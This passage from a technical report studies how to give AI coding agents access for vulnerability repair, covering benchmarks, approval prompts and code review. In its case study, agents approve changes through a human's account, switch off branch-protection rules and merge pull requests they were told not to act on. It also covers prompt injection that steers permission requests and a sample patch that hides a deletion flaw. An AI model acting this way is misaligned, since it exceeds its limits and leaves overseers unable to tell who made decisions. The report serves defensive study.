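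Along with source code, the organizers supplied small programs that feed test inputs into each scored target's code. They drew the targets from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that, according to *OSS-CRS* (2026), provides reproducible builds for over 1,000 open-source projects. In the semifinal, they had adapted each repository separately, which took a lot of engineering. A maintainer who wants to give an agent similar builds and test programs for a project outside OSS-Fuzz would have to do that work first.

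The systems also ran on cloud machines and called commercial language models, so they were not sealed off. Five teams had collected sample inputs from public databases beforehand. The results therefore support preparing inputs in advance more than cutting off the network.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the systems' code and logs and interviewed the teams. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system. They count 25 unplanted flaws, while DARPA counts 18. They conclude that stability accounts for most of the difference in scores. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. Another system stopped when its main scheduling machine ran out of memory. The winner allowed 30 minutes for each patch. Building Wireshark took so much of that time that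 the system failed to fix a flaw that one of its own agents could repair in the laboratory.

Smaller mismatches caused failures too. Some systems ran each attack only once, so they discarded valid ones whose flaw did not appear until the second run. One Java project came with its own copy of a testing tool, which replaced the version the systems had installed. Better preparation, rather than a GitHub token, would have helped with these problems.

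Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the competition, the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in a paid follow-up that ended in March 2026, and that DARPA also tracked how they engaged with the projects' maintainers during that work.

### Working without a demonstration of the flaw

An input that triggers the vulnerability is one of the most useful things a bundle can contain. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreRepair*, measured what its absence costs a repair tool called LoopRepair. The test covered 35 flaws in C and C++ programs:

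| Model | Fixed without the triggering test | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

The researchers judged each patch with the same test that LoopRepair received in the second column, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the patch to that test.

The paper's own system, ExploreRepair, works without the triggering test. It receives the code and the approximate location of the flaw, and three agents investigate separately. One traces how the relevant functions and files connect, one works out what the developers intended, and one writes and runs its own attack. Further steps compare their findings and combine their patches. This extra work inside the sandbox made up for the missing test. ExploreRepair fixed 18 of the 35 flaws with GPT-5.6 Luna and 22 with DeepSeek, slightly more than LoopRepair fixed with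 the test.

Even with a credential, an agent often couldn't have obtained a demonstration of the vulnerability. Tran and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities, of which only 4.1% had a public demonstration within a year of disclosure. A private bug report may include one, but trusted software can copy that report into the agent's bundle without giving the agent a credential.

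### Fixed pipelines and free exploration

Researchers have argued for years about how much freedom a repair agent needs. A 2024 system called Agentless uses a language model in a fixed sequence of steps, first to locate the fault and then to write a patch, and the model never chooses what to do next. The system's success suggested that more freedom isn't necessarily better and that a simple program could do much of what an elaborate agent did.

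Later agents that explore freely do modestly better than Agentless. *ContextBench* (2026) compared Agentless with four such agents on ordinary bugs and feature requests, using GPT-5 for all of them. Agentless solved 45.2% of the tasks, while the others solved 47.2% to 51.2%. Agentless also found fewer of the files that experts considered necessary (60.9%, compared with 68.2% to 73.3%), which may explain part of the gap.

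Exploration seems to matter more for vulnerabilities. *VulnResolver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a pipeline modelled on Agentless that resolved 48.8% of the security issues in a benchmark, and added two agents to run before it. One follows function calls and definitions through the repository. The other inserts checks into the code and runs a known attack to see which check fails. With the agents' reports, the same pipeline resolved 75.0% of the issues.

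Both agents explored a local copy of the code, so this doesn't show that agents need live access. Neither task requires a GitHub token. An agent for the extractor could do the same in a sealed sandbox if the bundle contains the whole repository and a working build. *AgenticRepair* (2026) had a similar result, repairing 150 of 200 vulnerabilities with all the dependencies, build scripts and attack scripts installed in advance.

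Supplying only the relevant files to save space is riskier. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) found that a compressed version of the right files worked as well as the full text and was about a third as long or less. However, the experiment identified the right files from the known solution, which a maintainer preparing a bundle for a new flaw doesn't have. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) points out that an agent can compensate for a poor starting selection by searching longer, but this works only if the agent has access to the missing files.

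Fixed pipelines also adapt poorly when a task needs several rounds of changes, as *Kimi-Dev* (2025) notes. Repairing the extractor becomes such a task if the Windows test fails. Trusted software can pass the failed test's log to a new run, but only if someone has planned for it.

### Running code without write access

To confirm the extractor flaw, the agent has to run the extractor on the hostile zip file and perhaps edit the source code to print extra information. It does both in its own copy of the code, so it doesn't need GitHub's Contents (write) permission, which controls changes to the project's copy.

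An agent can also test a fix without pushing it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes an agent that edits a fresh copy of the project. After each edit, a separate program compiles the code, repeats the original attack and runs the existing tests. If anything fails, the agent sees the output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. This gives it most of the feedback that a CI workflow would provide.

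A test that needs another operating system is harder to run. The agent can't use a Linux sandbox to check how the extractor behaves on Windows, and the usual way to start the project's Windows tests is to push a branch. A trusted program can push the branch for the agent, or the project can provide a Windows sandbox.

It is less clear how much being able to run code improves the patch itself. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several approaches on 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Three agents using Claude Sonnet 4 without internet access produced 41, 29 and 22 correct patches. The same model produced only 4 when it had to write each patch in one attempt from the vulnerable file and the location of the fix. The agents cost at least 26 times as much per vulnerability.

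Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found almost no benefit from letting agents run code when fixing bugs. They gave Claude Code and Codex 200 ordinary bugs, once with full freedom to run code and once with the project's libraries removed and instructions not to run tests. The restriction lowered the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In a stricter trial on 100 of the bugs, they blocked the test commands, and Claude Code fixed 63 instead of 67.

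The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues changed only whether agents could run code, and their restricted agents could still search the repository and revise their work. In *Vul4Py*, the model without an agent could not run code, search or revise. The *Vul4Py* agents also received the commands for the tests that would grade them, so they could keep trying until they passed. Much of their advantage over the model alone may have come from searching, revising and having those tests.

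Agents also tend to choose weak tests. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had passed the agents' own checks. Rerunning those checks wouldn't have helped, but a test failure on Windows or a reviewer's objection might have. This is the best reliability argument for giving agents outside feedback, whether they fetch it with a credential or trusted software delivers it.

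Running the code also helps with triage. An agent may be able to repair the extractor just by reading its code, but a maintainer who doubts the report will want to see the file appear outside the folder.

### Vendors' figures on validation

Vendors publish figures that suggest validation works, though outsiders can't check them. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days. The service had identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI also described how results had improved during the trial period:

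| Measure | Change reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Noise in repeated scans, in one case | Down 84% |
| Findings with exaggerated severity | Down more than 90% |
| False positives across all repositories | Down more than 50% |

These percentages have no baseline. A fall of half could take false positives from 80% of findings to 40%, or from 10% to 5%, which would be very different for a maintainer. The counts of findings also leave out how many the projects' engineers confirmed. OpenAI says that validation can reduce false positives further when the user sets up an environment tailored to the project, which is a reason to prepare that environment carefully whatever credential the agent has.

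GitHub's Agentic Autofix writes fixes for security alerts, then re-runs the tool that detected the flaw and the project's own tests. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira says customers fixed their backlog of alerts at four times the rate of a human-only baseline. GitHub measured this on the previous version of Autofix, which only suggested fixes, so the figure can't show whether re-running detection and tests helps. It also measures how many alerts customers fixed, not how many patches were correct.

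Re-running the detector is still worthwhile because it catches a patch that leaves the original pattern in place. It is less useful against the faulty path check in the extractor, because a scanner may well accept any check on the destination folder, including one that confuses `/srv/app/uploads` with `/srv/app/uploads-old`.

### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Independent researchers have checked patches by hand and got quite different results. For the AI Cyber Challenge study, Zhang and colleagues ran two agents on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions and examined every patch that passed the automatic checks. Bui and colleagues examined all the patches in *Vul4Py* that defeated the attack and passed the project's tests.

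| Source of the patches | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, AI Cyber Challenge flaws | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval, AI Cyber Challenge flaws | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| All approaches in *Vul4Py* | 104 | 6 (6%) |

The tests probably account for much of the difference. In *Vul4Py*, each attack test came from the developers who fixed the real flaw, so it checked what they knew was important. A newly reported flaw has no such test, so the 6% is optimistic for an agent working on the extractor. The competition figures may be too pessimistic for current agents, because both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

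Ordinary tests are also useful. In *Vul4Py*, 119 patches stopped the attack, but 15 of them failed the project's other tests. If the bundle includes only the attack, nobody will notice this damage until later.

Some of the wrong patches in the competition study hid a crash without correcting the error behind it, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others fixed one path to the flaw and left another open. One case, which closely resembles the running example, involved Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. A flaw let an archive write outside the chosen folder through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The patch should only have checked where the archive's relative links led, but it rewrote them as absolute links. This stopped the attack and passed the automatic checks, but it also made the library change its users' files.

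The more accurate systems in the competition did better than either laboratory agent. About 16% of the winning team's patches and 21% of the runner-up's were incorrect. The accurate systems tended to test each patch against several attacks, run the repaired program on random inputs for a few minutes, or ask a model to criticise the fix. An agent can run the first two checks in a sandbox without a GitHub credential. For the extractor, testing against several attacks would mean trying backslashes, encoded dots, symbolic links and folders with similar names, as well as the `../outside.txt` entry from the original report.

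## Whether human review makes up for broad access

The extractor's maintainer might give an agent a broad login and rely on people to stop its mistakes. The agent's harness can ask a person for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file, and a reviewer can read the pull request and accept or reject it before the fix reaches the main branch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that approval prompts check what an agent does, whereas code review checks what it produces. Researchers know little about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other.

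| What a misled agent does | Approval prompt | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Sends private code to another site | Can stop it, if the user recognises the command | Comes too late |
| Moves a release tag | Can stop it | Never happens, because there is no pull request |
| Changes a script that the CI tests run | Can stop it, if the prompt shows the edit | May come after CI has run the script |
| Pushes a fix that contains a new flaw | Shows the push, but probably not the flaw | Can catch it before users get it |

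Code review can't make up for broad read access, because an agent can leak what it reads without opening a pull request. Review can make up for some write access, but only if the agent can't bypass it.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove users are careless. But in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

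Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that the testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a second model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. Automatic review did less well in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, where a second model still let some attacks through.

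Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run the extractor's tests looks routine, but approving it also runs any hostile code in those tests.

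Users can save a permission so that the agent runs similar commands without asking again. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people and found that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, while only 3 read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

Like a persistent credential, a saved permission outlasts the task that prompted it. If the maintainer permanently allows every command that begins with `gh` so that the agent can read issue 412, the agent can later merge a pull request without asking. The file that stores the permission may also contain a secret from the approved command. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *From Approval to Abuse* (October 2026) that text in a repository can influence which permissions an agent asks its user to grant.

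Fewer and better prompts should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approves actions inside a sandbox. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they read them, although many rejections probably have nothing to do with security.

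For the extractor, the maintainer could approve one plan to read issue 412, edit the path check and push to `agent/fix-extractor`. Trusted software would then have to block any action outside that plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents sometimes did more than users had asked while staying within their permissions, and that they looked for another way when a user refused their request.

### Approvals submitted by agents

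Code review usually requires someone other than the author to approve a change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how agents can satisfy this requirement without anyone being able to tell whether a person made the decision.

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. He and two engineers used many Claude Code sessions at once to write, review and merge changes. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji's sessions used his login, which could approve and merge pull requests and change the rules that protected the main branch.

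The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted its records to show that a second person had approved every change. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions. The data covered 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, of which he linked 657 to agents. For each merge outside the 63 made by a bot that updates dependencies, he checked whether the exact version merged had both a non-author's approval and a passing test beforehand:

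| Period | Merges | Approved and tested beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could skip approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October, when the team sometimes switched the rule off | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, with the rule enforced | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| Merges into the main branch from 3 October | 263 | 263 (100%) |

GitHub blocked any merge into the main branch that lacked an approval or a passing test. But in 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from one of Manji's agent sessions, which submitted it through his account, and GitHub recorded it as his. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs that an agent had worked on it.

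Manji decided on some of those 71 changes himself and asked a session to pass on his decisions. He left others to sessions that he told to review critically, and he kept no record of which were which. Engineers approved the other 192 merges, but one of the two engineers also used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked the findings and made the decision.

Before 3 October, agents had also switched off the rules meant to control them. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The transcripts show that every change Manji found to the branch rules came from an agent session. Agents did not reliably follow written instructions either. In August, Manji told one to research a question and take no action, but it merged two pull requests.

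The rules also didn't cover every branch. On 14 October an agent merged a chain of seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. It merged six of them before their tests had run, with approvals that applied to earlier versions. The main safeguard still worked, because the combined change needed a new approval and a passing test to enter the main branch.

This is one participant's account of a three-person team, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers he surveyed, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. He had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. The case can't show how common the problem is, but its records, which reflect badly on Manji himself, show that a complete set of approvals may not prove that people made the decisions.

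### Rules about who can approve

**Separate bot identities.** If each agent has its own account or GitHub App, GitHub can distinguish its approvals from a person's. A separate identity isn't enough, because an agent with permission to open pull requests can also give approvals. Manji proposes naming only people in the code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which code. If the project then requires a code owner's approval, a bot's approval won't meet the requirement. The agents also must not have access to the developers' own logins.

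Some teams instead ask agents to record who made each decision. An agent can write this record without the named person's involvement, so it is weak evidence unless that person confirms it through an account that no agent can use. Hidden comments that record approvals have the same weakness.

Branch protection rules can require an approval and a passing test, and they can also cancel an approval when somebody pushes new code. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals this way across 84 pull requests. For the extractor, this would stop an agent from getting a good path check approved and then replacing it with a bad one. The rules need to cover every branch the project wants to control, and no agent should have permission to change the rules.

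Suppose a bot opens the extractor's pull request, and an agent with the maintainer's login then pushes another commit and approves the result. GitHub would normally count the approval because the maintainer's account didn't open the pull request. An optional GitHub rule requires approval from someone other than whoever pushed last, which should stop the agent's approval from counting. Manji hasn't tested whether the rule applies when the last push only brings the branch up to date.

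GitHub's Copilot coding agent can't approve or merge its own pull request. If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task doesn't count, so a second person must review the work. A project with only one maintainer would need to find another reviewer. These rules don't help when another company's agent uses a person's login.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, first published August 2026) describes these limits on Copilot. Farrag and Saber analysed 121 archived documents, including manuals for four coding tools and 18 policy documents from seven companies, and identified 15 mechanisms that block a step until a person or program has checked it. The vendors state the default setting for only six. Farrag and Saber infer that the other nine, including required approvals, code-owner review and the rule about the last push, are off until a user turns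 them on, so a maintainer should check a repository's settings before relying on any of them.

An approval shows that an account approved a change, but not what anyone read or understood. For example, according to GitHub's documentation, CI workflows don't run on a Copilot agent's pull request by default until somebody with write access approves them. This helps guard against altered test scripts, but the person can approve the workflows without reading anything.

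Some products also let an agent give the approval. Cursor, a coding tool, can approve pull requests below a risk level the user sets, though its terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. On 1 September 2026 GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code reviewer approve changes, a setting that is off by default. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether it was an approval. The pull request's own records show whether it was, which is how Manji could count approvals.

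Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than what teams do, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Later readers disproved five of their eight original claims that a document did not address some point, so their remaining claims of this kind deserve some caution.

### More pull requests than reviewers can read

Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that the person has time to read what they approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

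The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Other things changed at the company too, so the researchers estimated the effect of AI tools by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting them with that of colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. They attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI. This estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

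Reviewing didn't keep pace:

| Measure | Change over the study |
|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | About twice as many |
| Share reviewed by any person | 89% → 68% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% → 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% → 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% throughout |

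Reviewers are unlikely to have examined twice as many changes as closely as before, although an approval without comment may follow a careful reading. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than comparable ones by the same author in the same month.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately more bug fixes. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but provide little evidence about vulnerabilities. Developers revert a change only once they know it is bad, and a flaw like the one in the extractor can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

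The company had unlimited AI budgets and was keen to use them, so other companies may see a smaller rise in volume. Its experience also shows what can happen when a company counts merged pull requests but sets no matching target for review.

Agents that repair vulnerabilities could create similar pressure. If each of Cloudflare's 7,245 findings led to a patch that took half an hour to review, one person would need more than 3,600 hours, or about two years of work, to review them all.

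### Making review workable

Supporters of human review can reply that people don't need to give every patch the same attention. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. Batching similar patches, attaching evidence to each one and ranking them by risk could help a project do this, though the company's experience isn't a test of these methods.

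Reviewing patches in a batch works well when the same flaw occurs in several places. If four repositories contain the extractor's faulty helper, one reviewer can study the repair once and then look for differences between the four patches. The batch has to stay small enough to read. Bashi AI's chain of pull requests became a single change of 1,325 lines in 56 files, and we can't tell from its records whether the final reviewer examined the combined change as closely as the separate parts.

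Evidence attached to a patch can save reviewers from repeating routine work. Each patch could come with the original attack, its result before and after the fix, the project's test results, and the exact version tested. GitHub's Agentic Autofix does some of this by re-running the scanner and the tests. Trusted software should run the checks and attach the results, because a hijacked agent could invent them. Merge tools also need to read the right result. One of Bashi AI's scripts read a summary instead of the required test's result and recorded four merges as having passed when they had not.

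In a survey at Bashi AI, engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or unusual values. One engineer reran a test that had passed in CI, and it failed three times out of five. Reading the diff alone or confirming what CI already showed added little. Only two engineers answered the survey, but their experience fits the AI Cyber Challenge study, in which many wrong patches passed automatic checks.

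Risk ranking lets reviewers spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm. Ordinary code can assign a high risk to any patch that handles outside input, logins, file paths or CI scripts. A model can raise that rating but shouldn't be able to lower it, since text in the pull request could mislead the model. Nearly every security fix, including the extractor's, would rank high under this rule, so ranking saves time mainly by reducing review of other work, such as corrections to documentation.

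### A patch that fixes one flaw and adds another

Suppose the agent proposes this repair to the extractor, where `target` is the full path of the uploads folder:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(target, entry.filename))
if os.path.commonpath([target, path]) != target:
    if os.path.exists(path):
        os.remove(path)  # clear any partly written file
    raise UnsafeEntry(entry.filename)
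```

The patch correctly compares whole folder names, so it rejects both `../outside.txt` and `../uploads-old/data.txt`. But before it rejects an entry, it deletes any file that already exists at that location. A malicious archive with an entry named `../config.yml` can now delete the program's configuration file, although it can no longer overwrite it.

The agent's regression test passes. It extracts `../outside.txt` into an empty folder and checks that no file appears one level up. No file was there before, so the test can't detect a deletion. The approval prompts don't reveal one either, because they show only that the agent wants to run the tests and push a branch.

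A reviewer would need several pieces of information to catch the flaw:

| Information | What the reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full diff | The code deletes a file before it rejects the entry |
| The threat model | Strangers supply the archives, so they choose which file it deletes |
| The test's starting conditions | No file exists outside the uploads folder |
| A list of files before and after an attack on an existing `config.yml` | The configuration file disappears |

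The comment beside the deletion makes it look like sensible tidying, so a hurried reviewer might miss it. An AI reviewer might miss it too, and a person who checks only the AI's findings would then have nothing to investigate.

A better test would start with a `config.yml` outside the uploads folder, extract the hostile archive, and check that the file is still there and unchanged. This test fails on the original code, which overwrites the file, and on the patch, which deletes it. Trusted software could run it on every proposed repair to the extractor, using a copy of the test that the agent can't edit.

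A reviewer who finds the deletion should request changes rather than approve the patch on condition that someone fixes it later. An engineer at Bashi AI gave two pull requests this kind of conditional approval. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the pull requests before anyone had met the conditions.
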